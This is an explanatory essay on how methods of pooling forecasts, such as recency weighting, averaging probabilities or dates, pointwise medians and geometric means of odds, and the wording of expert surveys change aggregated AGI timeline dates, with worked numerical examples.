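A pooled date can also move because the group of forecasters changes. Metaculus illustrates this with a five-day question about a probability. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% but withdraws after three days, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. Although none of them changes a forecast, the community's median starts at 70%, drops to 60% when Cedar joins, and drops to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

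It is hard to tell from a pooled date alone whether forecasters changed their minds or the group of forecasters changed. In spring 2022, the Metaculus community's date for the first AGI moved about six years earlier, to 2036, after several impressive AI papers. The number of forecasters on the question had also grown by a quarter in a month, from 284 to 354. The date may have moved because existing forecasters updated or because newcomers with earlier dates joined.

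The pooled result depends on who joins the group in the first place, too. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey of 33 people with excellent records on political questions, whose median answer gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. Samotsvety's members also had excellent records, but in January 2023 they gave an average chance of 31% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two exercises and slightly different definitions of AGI may each explain some of the difference. But Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time thinking about AI, and the group warned that people who found the topic important might have been more likely to take part.

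The best way to rule out changes in membership as the cause of a shift is to compare the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) did this for a question about AI's importance by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale of technological impact. Among the 264 experts and expert forecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the forecasters' by 0.39.

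*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post, follows named forecasters and includes only those who had published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. Everyone in it who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. This is better evidence that people changed their minds than a falling median would be, although people who publish repeated forecasts are hardly a random sample.

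### Lists that mix different kinds of answer

So far every entry has been a forecaster's median date, but collections of public predictions are rarely so consistent. Suppose five people all have the same lognormal curve, with a median of ten years and a spread of 1. Each will say 3.7 years if they give the most likely time, 10 if they give the median, and 36 if they give the time by which they are 90% confident the event will have happened. If three of the five answer in the same way, the pooled date is their answer. Taking the median therefore limits the effect of a few odd entries, but it doesn't help when most people have answered a different question.

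AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows how much interpretation it takes to compile a real list of dates. It contains 65 public predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, removed survey results, duplicates and some entries from biased sources. It then looked in each statement for up to two dates, one when the speaker thought AI more likely than not and one when they thought it less likely than not.

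"AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 both as the date at which AI is still unlikely and as the date from which it is more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first kind of date, and the speaker may think AI unlikely long after 2080. "AI will obviously exist before 3000" is recorded as a prediction that AI is more likely than not from the year 3000, though the speaker probably expects it far sooner. The recorded date also depends on the question, since someone who expects AI by 2020 but is asked about 2060 will say yes, and 2060 goes into the list.

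The median "more likely than not" date was 2037, and the median "less likely than not" date was 2033. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier converted each statement into a single median date, and the median of those dates was 2030. The means were 2067 under both of AI Impacts' readings and 2046 under Armstrong and Sotala's. AI Impacts called its own means fairly meaningless because a few extreme outliers influenced them so much.

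All three medians come from the same selection of speakers, so the seven-year range between them is less reassuring than it looks. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, so a list with more people from one group would have a different median. When AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, and in one case the survey date was two years earlier. Still, people with surprising views probably have more reason to announce them.

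More recent collections have similar problems. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) presents the same comparison of forecasters as a chart and labels every point a median. One row is the pooled forecast of nearly two thousand people in the Metaculus community, and a median of the rows would give it the same weight as Kokotajlo's forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* acknowledges that some forecasters used different definitions of AGI and that its 80% ranges are partly guesswork.

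If a form for our five forecasters stops at 20 years, two of them will tick "later". Their answers still rank after the other three, so the median is still 10 years. An analyst who enters those two answers as 20 years gets the right median but a mean of 12 years instead of 21. Leaving them out lowers the median to 6 years, because only 4, 6 and 10 remain.

A limit can also distort the date that each forecaster submits. On Metaculus, users can't put any probability outside the range of a question with a closed boundary. A forecaster with a median of ten years and a spread of 1 gives a 24% chance that the wait exceeds twenty years. If the range closes at twenty years and she scales up the rest of her curve to fill it, her median falls to 7.3 years. Metaculus recommends closed boundaries only when the answer can't fall outside the range, but a date usually can. For example, a question about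 the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as "later than March 29, 2022", the last date on its chart.

Some surveys ask how likely an event is by a deadline, and then when it would happen if it met that deadline. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, their median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster who gave exactly these answers would have only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, since half of 80% is 40%, and a 60% chance by 2065. Her median date without the condition would be in the late 2050s.

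### Old forecasts

A list of dates can also become outdated. Suppose a forecaster with a median of four years and a spread of 1 submits her date and never updates it. If the event hasn't happened four years later, the list still gives the present day as her median. Her actual median must now be later, even if she has learned nothing else.

Her original curve gave a 50% chance to a wait of more than four years. Now that four years have passed, only that half is still possible, so her new median is halfway through it, where the original curve reaches 75%. This is 4·exp(0.674), or 7.85, years from the start. Her median is now about 3.9 years away, almost as far as when she began, although her model is the same.

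Suppose all five of our original forecasters have a spread of 1 and none has updated after four years. Their entries are now 0, 2, 6, 21 and 56 years from the present, with a median of 6. If they had updated only on the event not having happened, the entries would be about 3.9, 5.4, 8.6, 22 and 56 years, with a median of 8.6. The forecasts with the earliest dates become outdated fastest, because more of their probability lay in the years that have passed. In the MIRI collection, AI researchers' predictions made before 2000 have a median date of 1988.

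Old entries can also make a pooled date too late if news since then has led people to expect the event sooner. In 2020 the Metaculus community's median for AGI was about fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours, but by February 2026 it was 2033. Any forecast left over from 2020 would probably have pulled the 2026 median toward a date its author no longer believed.

Metaculus deals with this by giving more weight to recent forecasts. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to exp(√n). To find the weighted median, one sorts the forecasts by the date they predict and adds up their weights until the sum reaches half the total weight.

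With a hundred forecasters, the newest forecast has about nineteen times the weight of the 50th oldest and eight thousand times the weight of the oldest. The newest twelve together have half the total weight, and the oldest fifty have less than 4%. If ten more people join, they get about 42% of the weight. This fits Metaculus's aim that, on a question with n forecasters, roughly √n new or updated forecasts should be enough to change the community's prediction substantially.

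In a small group, the order in which forecasters answer can matter as much as their answers. For five forecasters, the recency weights from oldest to newest are about 9%, 14%, 19%, 25% and 32%. If our five answered in the order 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 years, the weighted median is 25 years. In the reverse order, it is 6 years. A plain median would be 10 years in both cases. Recency weights suit large groups better than small ones, but even in a large group, a rush of newcomers after an exciting announcement can strongly influence the result.

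The weights also depend on the order in which forecasts were made, not on their age. If nobody has added or updated a forecast for three years, the newest one is three years old and still has the largest weight. To limit this, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime, or two years on a question open for twenty, unless the user updates or reaffirms it. Withdrawals remove stale answers, but they also change the panel, as Bailey's withdrawal did.

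Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, proposed weights that depend on signs of a real shift in opinion. For each moment in a question's history, their method estimates the probability that forecasts before and after it follow different patterns. A forecast then gets more weight in the median the more likely it is to have come after the shift. Forecasts from just before a sudden change of opinion lose most of their weight, however recent they are. The method is for probabilities of a single outcome, not dates, and a panel of five would give it very little evidence of a shift.

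## Combining whole distributions instead of single dates

Organisers who collect each forecaster's whole cumulative curve can pool the curves and then find the median of the result. This keeps the information about each forecaster's uncertainty, which a list of medians omits. But different pooling rules can give very different dates. Suppose the five forecasters with medians of 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 years each submit a lognormal curve with a spread of 1. Their pooled median can be anywhere from 10 to 21 years, depending on the rule.

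### Four pooling rules

Here are four common rules for combining the distributions of n forecasters. Fᵢ(t) is the probability forecaster i gives to the event having happened by time t, and Tᵢ(p) is the time at which Fᵢ reaches probability p.

- Probability averaging takes the mean of the probabilities at each date: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n.
- Quantile averaging takes the mean of the dates at each probability: T(p) = [T₁(p) + … + Tₙ(p)]/n.
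- The pointwise median takes the middle probability at each date: F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t).
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, O = F/(1 − F), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability, F = O/(1 + O).

On a graph with dates along the bottom and probabilities up the side, probability averaging works vertically and quantile averaging horizontally. For the five forecasters, the rules give these results:

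| Rule | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 2.2 years | 12.2 years | 84 years |
| Quantile averaging | 5.8 years | 21 years | 76 years |
| Pointwise median | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1 years | 13.1 years | 42 years |

The pointwise median reproduces the curve of the forecaster whose median is 10 years. All five curves have the same spread, so they never cross, and hers is in the middle at every date.

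### Averaging probabilities

At 10 years, the forecasters' probabilities are 82%, 70%, 50%, 18% and 4%. Two are above 50% and two are below, so 10 years is the median of medians. But the two sceptics are further below 50% than the two optimists are above it, so the average probability is 45%. The average doesn't reach 50% until 12.2 years.

Unlike the median of medians, probability averaging depends on how far each forecaster's probability is from 50%. The two methods agree if the distances above and below 50% balance, which they may not.

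The average of the curves describes the beliefs of someone who thinks exactly one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which. That person must allow for both the most optimistic forecaster's earliest dates and the most sceptical one's latest dates, so the pooled range is very wide. Each forecaster's 90% date is 13 times as far away as her 10% date, but the pooled 90% date is 38 times as far away as the pooled 10% date.

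The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled distribution is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. Any disagreement about the mean date therefore makes the pooled distribution wider. In this example, the pooled standard deviation is about 73 years.

Averaging probabilities can make the pooled forecast too cautious. A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, note a concern in earlier literature that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters gives a distribution that is too wide. If the forecasters have different evidence, someone who had all of it could usually be more confident than any of them, but averaging their probabilities produces a less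 confident forecast.

### Averaging dates

Quantile averaging gives a median of 21 years because 21 is the arithmetic mean of the five medians. At any probability, a lognormal forecast with median m and spread 1 gives a date of m·exp(z) years, where z is the point below which a standard normal distribution has that probability. Since exp(z) is the same for all five forecasts, their average date is 21·exp(z) years. The pooled forecast is also lognormal, with a median of 21 years and a spread of 1.

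In the quantile-averaged distribution, the 90% date is 13 times the 10% date, as it is for each forecaster alone. The standard deviation is 45 years, the average of the forecasters' own. Their disagreement about the median does not make the pooled distribution wider. The mean is 34.6 years, the same as under probability averaging. Taylor and Meng credit earlier researchers with proving that both rules always give the average of the forecasters' means, and that quantile averaging gives the smaller variance.

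The difference is clearest when two forecasters are confident and far apart. Suppose one expects an event in 2030 and the other in 2050, each with a bell curve and a standard deviation of two years. Probability averaging gives a curve with two peaks and less than a 1% chance that the event happens between 2035 and 2045. Quantile averaging gives a single peak in 2040 and a 99% chance that the event happens in that decade, which both forecasters had almost ruled out.

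Quantile averaging makes sense if the two forecasters share a sound estimate of the uncertainty but made separate errors in placing the centre, because averaging would cancel some of the error. It makes little sense if they hold rival theories, one of which is right. Probability averaging suits that case better, but its median is still 2040, a year in which neither forecaster expects the event.

Another difficulty with averaging quantiles for dates is that the result depends on the scale. An analyst who averages the logarithms of the dates gets the geometric mean at each probability. For our five forecasters, this lowers the median from 21 years to 12.9 and gives a 10–90% range of 3.6 to 47 years. Probability averaging and the pointwise median (with an odd number of forecasters) give the same answer on either scale because they use only the probabilities at each date.

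A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to "never" has no 90% date to average, so a curve pooled by averaging dates has no dates beyond 80% either. If one of the five forecasters does this, averaging probabilities gives the group a 4% chance of "never". The pointwise median gives it no chance, because the other four curves all approach 100%.

Quantile averaging can also be ambiguous if a curve is flat in the middle. For example, a forecaster may think a Mars mission can leave in one launch window or the next, but not between them. If she gives the first window a 40% chance, her curve stays at 40% until the second opens, and Taylor and Meng point out that it is unclear which date to use for 40%. One convention is to take the earliest date at which the curve reaches the probability. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) define a quantile this way in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*.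 They trace quantile averaging to a 1912 work by the biologist Vincent, and some researchers still call it Vincentization.

### The middle curve

The pointwise median removes the need to choose between vertical and horizontal pooling, at least with an odd number of forecasters. According to Taylor and Meng, Hora and colleagues showed in 2013 that the middle probability at each date gives the same curve as the middle date at each probability.

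To see why, suppose that the median of five forecasters' 30% dates is eight years from now. Three of the five reach 30% in eight years or less, so they give the event at least a 30% chance by then. Three, counting the middle forecaster again, reach 30% in eight years or more, so they give it at most a 30% chance by then. The median probability at eight years is therefore 30%. The same argument works for any other probability, as long as the curves are continuous and keep rising.

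When whole curves are pooled by pointwise median, the median of the pooled curve is the median of the forecasters' medians. Collecting whole curves therefore gives the same headline date as asking only for medians, but it also gives pooled estimates for the rest of the curve.

With an even number of forecasters, the vertical and horizontal medians can differ. The median of two numbers is their mean, so with two forecasters the vertical median averages their probabilities and the horizontal median averages their quantiles. If their medians are 4 and 25 years and both have a spread of 1, the vertical median curve reaches 50% at 10 years and the horizontal one at 14.5. The 10–90% ranges are 1.7 to 59 years and 4 to 52 years, respectively.

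With a hundred forecasters, the two middle answers are usually so close that the direction hardly matters. In a small or divided group, an analyst can avoid the problem by always using the lower of the two middle probabilities, which corresponds to the later of the two middle dates, but this makes every pooled date a little later.

A more serious weakness is that the middle forecaster can be a different person at each date, so the pooled curve may match nobody's beliefs. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

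| | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 15 | In years 6–10 | In years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 43% | 45% | 3% | 2% |
| Ben | 41% | 62% | 80% | 21% | 18% |
| Carla | 5% | 44% | 82% | 39% | 38% |
| Pointwise median | 40% | 44% | 80% | 4% | 36% |
| Probability average | 29% | 50% | 69% | 21% | 19% |

All three forecasters think the event is slightly more likely in years 6–10 than in years 11–15, but the pointwise median makes it nine times as likely in the later period. The pooled curve matches Anna's at year 5, Carla's at year 10 and Ben's at year 15, and the apparent jump after year 10 comes from switching between their curves. Averaging the probabilities can't reverse a comparison that all the forecasters agree on, because the pooled chance for a period is then the average of their chances for that period.

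The pointwise median also depends on whether forecasters give the chance by each date or the chance in each period. If we take the median of the original five forecasters' chances for years 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–50 and later, the five medians add up to only 91%. Metaculus' *FAQ* warns of the same effect in groups of related questions, where the community's probabilities need not add up to 100% even if only one of the outcomes can happen. Medians of cumulative probabilities never fall from one date to the next, so they always form a usable curve.

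### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between vertical and horizontal averaging. Their method places a straight line, sloping down to the right, across the forecasters' cumulative curves. The line crosses each curve once because the curves never fall. The average date and average probability of these crossing points give one point on the pooled curve, and repeating this as the line slides along gives the rest. The method becomes quantile averaging if the line is horizontal and probability averaging if it is vertical.

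The mean is the same at every angle, so the choice of angle affects only the shape and width of the pooled distribution. A slanted line always gives a smaller variance than a vertical one. If the forecasters' curves are symmetric, have a single peak and differ only in where they are centred, the variance grows steadily as the line gets steeper. In an example with two bell curves, Taylor and Meng found that the pooled distribution had two peaks only when the line was steeper than about 85 degrees.

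An angle on a graph depends on how the axes are drawn, so the choice of date scale affects the result. Averaging the original five forecasters' curves at 45 degrees gives a median of about 16.4 years if a hundred years takes up as much space as the whole probability scale, and about 14.9 if fifty years does. Taylor and Meng rescale the date axis to a fixed length, but someone still has to choose where it ends, and that choice matters when there is a long tail of late dates.

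They recommend choosing the angle that would have worked best on past forecasts. This is practical for weekly Covid deaths or electricity prices, where results come in often. It is much harder for the arrival of a new technology, which happens once. An analyst without a record of similar forecasts would have to choose the angle by judgement, and could get any median from 12.2 to 21 years.

A common way to score a cumulative curve is to add up, over all dates, the squared differences between it and the ideal curve, which is 0% before the event and 100% from then on. Under this score, vertical, horizontal and angular averages never do worse than the average score of the forecasters in the group.

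### Multiplying odds

The geometric mean of odds gives a median of 13.1 years for the five forecasters, a little later than probability averaging. Its 90% date is only about ten times its 10% date, a smaller ratio than any single forecaster's. Under this rule, forecasters who are nearly certain have a large influence on the result. The most sceptical forecaster gives the event about a 0.3% chance of happening within four years, which sharply lowers the pooled odds for that date. The most optimistic gives it a 99% chance of happening within 42 years, which raises the pooled odds there.

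Jaime Sevilla recommends this rule as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), partly because it did well in tests and partly because it makes the group respond to evidence as a single rational forecaster would. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 10% and 90%, and both agree that new evidence should triple the odds. Their probabilities become 25% and 96%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 50% before the evidence and 75% after it, the same as tripling the odds of a single 50% forecast. Averaging the probabilities also gives 50% before the evidence, but only 61% after it.

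Probability averaging would also reach 75% if the analyst gave more weight to the forecaster who had considered the evidence more likely. A person unsure which of two theories was right would make this adjustment automatically. Averaging fails here because the analyst keeps the weights equal after seeing evidence that favours one forecaster.

The rule fails when a forecaster answers 0% or 100%. Odds of zero make the whole product zero, so one person who thinks an event is impossible before 2035 can force the pooled probability to 0% until then, whatever everyone else believes. Likewise, one person who is certain the event will happen by 2040 can force it to 100% from that year. If one forecaster says 0% and another says 100% for the same date, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

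Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme answers, for example by replacing 0% with 1%. But the size of the cap then affects the result. Suppose the most sceptical of the five forecasters now gives the event no chance within 10 years, and the other four keep their curves:

| Her 0% is replaced with | Geometric mean of odds | Probability average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 44.1% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 43.9% |
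| 0.01% | 16% | 43.9% |

The pooled probability halves because the analyst chose a different cap, even though the forecaster gave the same answer. On the other hand, a forecaster with strong evidence that the event won't happen for a decade would hardly affect the average of the probabilities. Sensitivity to extreme answers is useful when forecasters have good reasons for them, but it also lets careless answers distort the result.

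A scoring rule can discourage careless extremes before forecasts are pooled. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises her score by only 0.009 if she is right, but lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. For questions about dates and quantities, Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every forecaster's curve before scoring it, so that no outcome within the range has a density of zero.

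Some analysts then extremize the pooled odds by raising them to a power greater than 1, which pushes probabilities away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, our five forecasters' 10–90% range narrows from 4.1–42 years to 5.9–29 years. The median stays at 13.1 years because even odds equal 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Sevilla suggests considering extremizing when a community's past pooled forecasts have been underconfident.

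A related method for whole distributions, called the logarithmic opinion pool, takes the geometric mean of the heights of the forecasters' probability curves at each date and rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%. For the five forecasters, it gives a lognormal curve with a median of 12.9 years and a spread of 1. Averaging the logarithms of their dates also gives 12.9 years, but the two methods agree only because all five forecasters have the same spread.

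### Choosing a rule

Sevilla makes two main exceptions to the default. One is for curves from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, for which the analyst should average probabilities. For example, one model might assume that transformative AI will come from methods like today's, and another that it will come from emulated brains. To find the total chance by any date, the analyst multiplies the chance of each assumption by the event's chance under it, then adds the two products.

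Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance to a model in which the median is 10 years and a 30% chance to one in which the event is impossible. Under the first model, the event has a 76% chance of happening by year 20, so the overall chance is 70% of that, or 53%. The geometric mean of odds would be zero, because the odds are zero under the second model, even though the analyst thinks that model is probably wrong.

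The other exception is for badly calibrated outliers. Sevilla advises removing them if possible and using the geometric mean of odds, and otherwise choosing a rule that they affect less, such as the median. But Sevilla admits to having no good method for detecting them. A forecaster with an unusual date may be careless, or may know something that the others don't.

Models and opinions are not sharply distinct. One commenter objected that people's judgements are models too, and that models can share some assumptions. Sevilla tentatively suggested considering how far the forecasters rely on different information. Geometric means suit forecasters who combine information from independent sources, while probability averaging suits models that together cover every possibility without overlapping. Forecasts of AI dates often mix the two cases, since a forecaster may combine several formal models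 and then adjust the result by judgement.

The same commenter had used the median to pool estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude because each came from fitting a different curve to the same data. Sevilla preferred the mean, because a high estimate from even one plausible curve shows that the danger may be much greater than the others imply. The commenter was not persuaded. Sevilla suggested reporting both numbers, which would at least show readers how much the answer depends on the pooling rule.

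Sevilla also warns that none of the usual pooling rules give consistent answers when analysts convert probabilities to annual ones. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance each year and another gives it 20%. Averaging the annual chances gives 10.5% a year, or 67% over ten years. Averaging their ten-year chances, which are 10% and 89%, gives 49%. The geometric mean of odds is also inconsistent, giving a ten-year chance of 39% from the annual figures and 48% from the ten-year ones.

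For averaging probabilities, the ten-year calculation is better. If several years pass without the event, the forecaster who gave it 20% a year looks less credible, so the pooled annual chance should fall. Averaging the cumulative curves includes this decline, which a fixed 10.5% a year leaves out.

Finally, Sevilla warns against trying several rules and keeping the answer one likes best. For our five forecasters, the pointwise median gives 10 years and quantile averaging gives 21, so an analyst who wants an early or late date can get it by choosing the rule. Sevilla recommends publishing the 10%, 50% and 90% points and the number of forecasts, which shows the spread, but the analyst should also name the rule.

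### Dates on Metaculus

Metaculus publishes the best-known pooled dates, but its *FAQ* does not specify which rule applies to questions about dates. The *FAQ* describes the community prediction in general as a median weighted by recency, but its explanation of question groups refers to "a median or a weighted aggregate". A weighted pointwise median and a weighted average of probabilities would each fit some of this wording. With equal weights, the median would give our five forecasters 10 years and the average would give 12.2 years.

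"Community median" could mean either the median of the users' medians or the median of a pooled distribution. *Metaculus and medians* shows that the headline number for a 2022 question about monkeypox infections was the median of the community's pooled distribution. That does not identify which of the four rules produced the distribution, because the headline number would be a median under any of them.

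Users of the site do average probabilities within their own forecasts. They can build a distribution from up to five bell-like curves, called logistic distributions, and weight each one. A user who thinks a technology will arrive either soon after a breakthrough or decades later without one can enter a curve for each case. The result is a mixture of the two, which Sevilla recommends when assumptions are mutually exclusive.

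Pooling whole curves adds information only if forecasters believe the probabilities in their curves. In the monkeypox example, the community's median was about 248,000 infections, but its distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. The post calculated a mean of 4.7 million from the curve up to its 99th percentile, and nearly two-thirds of that came from the top 5% of the distribution. The post suggested that users had probably thought carefully about the middle of their curves and very little about the tails.

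The same could easily happen with dates. A forecaster with a median of 10 years and a lognormal spread of 1 has quartiles of about 5 and 20 years. If a website fits a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale to the same median and quartiles, her 90% date changes only from 36 to 39 years, but her 99% date changes from 102 to 168. She may never have considered either 99% date. The pointwise median will often filter out tail differences caused by the choice of curve, while probability averaging includes part of each one in the pooled curve.

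## How the wording of a survey question moves the pooled date

A small change in the wording of a survey question can move the pooled date by decades. Some of the best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 AI researchers took part. In the pooled forecast, the chance that machines could do every human task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could do every human job did not reach 50% until 2116.

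Both dates record what researchers thought in 2023. They are useful here because the survey's design shows how much the question's wording affected each date.

### The questions

The organisers invited around 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and about 15% took part. Katja Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the organisers kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong views would not be the main ones to reply.

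Half of the participants, chosen at random, got fixed-years questions, which asked for the probability that something would be possible within, say, 10, 20 or 40 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept the same format throughout. Because the formats were assigned at random, a large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the format.

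The organisers also described the event in two ways. High-level machine intelligence would exist once machines, without human help, could do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour would exist once machines could do the same for every occupation. For both definitions, the organisers told people to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

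An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A forecaster who accepts this should not predict that machines will be able to do every job much later than they can do every task.

### What the researchers answered

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers and a new analysis of them. The answers below are from people who had to name a number of years. The bracketed ranges run from the 15th to the 85th percentile, so they contain the middle 70% of answers.

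| Chance | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years (2–20) | 40 years (10–100) |
| 50% | 20 years (7–50) | 70 years (20–200) |
| 90% | 50 years (15–100) | 100 years (35–500) |

And here are the answers from people who had to name a probability:

| Time allowed | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
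| 40 years | 50% (10–95%) | not asked |
| 50 years | not asked | 10% (0–60%) |

For all tasks, the median 50% date was 20 years away among respondents who were asked for dates. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave medians of 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20 and 50% by year 40. A smooth curve through the first group's three median dates would give about 24%, 50% and 81% for the same years.

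The effect can be even larger for a single job. For retail sales, the median answer to the fixed-years question gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among people who had to name the 50% date themselves, about 85% named 2043 or earlier, so 2043 would have been an unusually late answer in that format.

Nobody has shown why this happens. Perhaps respondents take the years in the question as a hint about what range is reasonable, so someone with no firm opinion gives a middling probability to a middling date. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

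The answers also show why nobody pooled them by averaging the dates. The mean 50% date for all occupations was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away. About half of the 774 people given the occupations question were asked for dates, so a single answer of 300 million years could produce a mean that large. For all tasks, the mean was about 1,310 years and the median was 20.

### Tasks and occupations

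The gap between the two definitions is harder to explain than the gap between the two formats, because the questions differed in more than one way. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics. Thinking first about the hardest job to automate could easily make full automation seem further away.

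Grace and colleagues suggest two more possibilities from their experience of testing the questions. People may include physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but not when they imagine automating a task. They may also think about when employers will use the machines, despite the instruction not to. If so, the gap comes partly from people imagining different events and partly from the same event seeming nearer or further depending on what they have just been thinking about, and the survey can't separate these two effects.

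The organisers also asked people, more indirectly, how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated at the same pace. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years. The same survey therefore gives 19, 24 or 93 years to something like human-level AI, although the 19-year figure covers only each person's own area.

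### From three answers to a curve

Each participant gave only three points. Half the participants gave dates, and the other half gave probabilities. To combine the two kinds of answer, the organisers turned each person's three points into a cumulative probability curve.

They used the gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve whose height at time t is proportional to t^(k−1)·exp(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the cumulative probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at 4.9, 20 and 53 years, very close to the median answers for all tasks.

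But a curve with two adjustable numbers can match only two points exactly, and many people's third point doesn't fit. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast was 10% within one year, 50% within four and 90% within 25. A gamma curve through the first two points gives 99.8% by year 25, which reduces his chance of a longer delay from 10% to 0.2%.

The organisers' method of fitting the curve made such cases more likely. They minimised the sum of the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the curve's. By that measure, turning a 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning a 50% into 60%. Adamczewski found a respondent whose answer had changed in the first way, which multiplied the odds by 777. The usual alternative, the log loss, adds up −[p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)] over the three points, where p is the person's probability and q is the curve's. It penalises the change from 90% to 99.98%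 more than 25 times as heavily as the change from 50% to 60%.

Adamczewski informally estimated that the original method fitted more than 15% of respondents extremely poorly. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled curve hardly moved. Using the log loss or other standard families of curves also made little difference. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski did not fully understand why the effect was so small.

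The organisers then averaged everyone's probabilities at each date, which gave the published medians of 2047 and 2116.

### One survey, several dates

Adamczewski made two changes that mattered more. He merged the tasks and occupations answers, giving the two questions equal weight, and he took the pointwise median instead of the average. Here is his result next to his reruns of the original method:

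| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged questions, pointwise median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun's median for occupations is 2110, six years earlier than the published one.)

One could therefore report from the same survey that researchers gave full automation a 50% chance by 2047, or that they gave it a 20% chance by 2048. Each statement accurately describes a pooled curve.

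Merging the questions seems to account for most of the change in the 50% date. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate, his method gave median years very similar to the published ones. The pointwise median mostly changed the rest of the curve. Its 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the original method, so merging alone can't have produced it.

Adamczewski was highly confident about the flexible curves and moderately confident that merging was an improvement, but he had very low confidence in the switch to the median. That switch had a large effect on the result, while the flexible curves barely changed it. He chose the median only because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or dates.

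The geometric mean of odds was hardly usable because many people had answered 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves came so close to those values that a computer treated them as equal. Capping the extreme answers would have made the result depend largely on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average behaved roughly like the geometric mean of odds with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. That is a severe cap for a survey that asked half its participants for their 10% and 90% dates.

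### Why the two curves cross

For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the pointwise median starts below the average and later overtakes it. The highly polarised answers to the occupations question show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones, which pulled the average up. For 2080 and 2100, one large group answered near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain, but a sceptical minority pulled the average down.

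In a simplified version with eleven invented forecasters, each gives the event a 2% chance until a date of their own and a 98% chance afterwards.

| Year | Forecasters past their own date | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 3 | 28% | 2% |
| 2100 | 5 | 46% | 2% |
| 2110 | 6 | 54% | 98% |
| 2500 | 8 | 72% | 98% |

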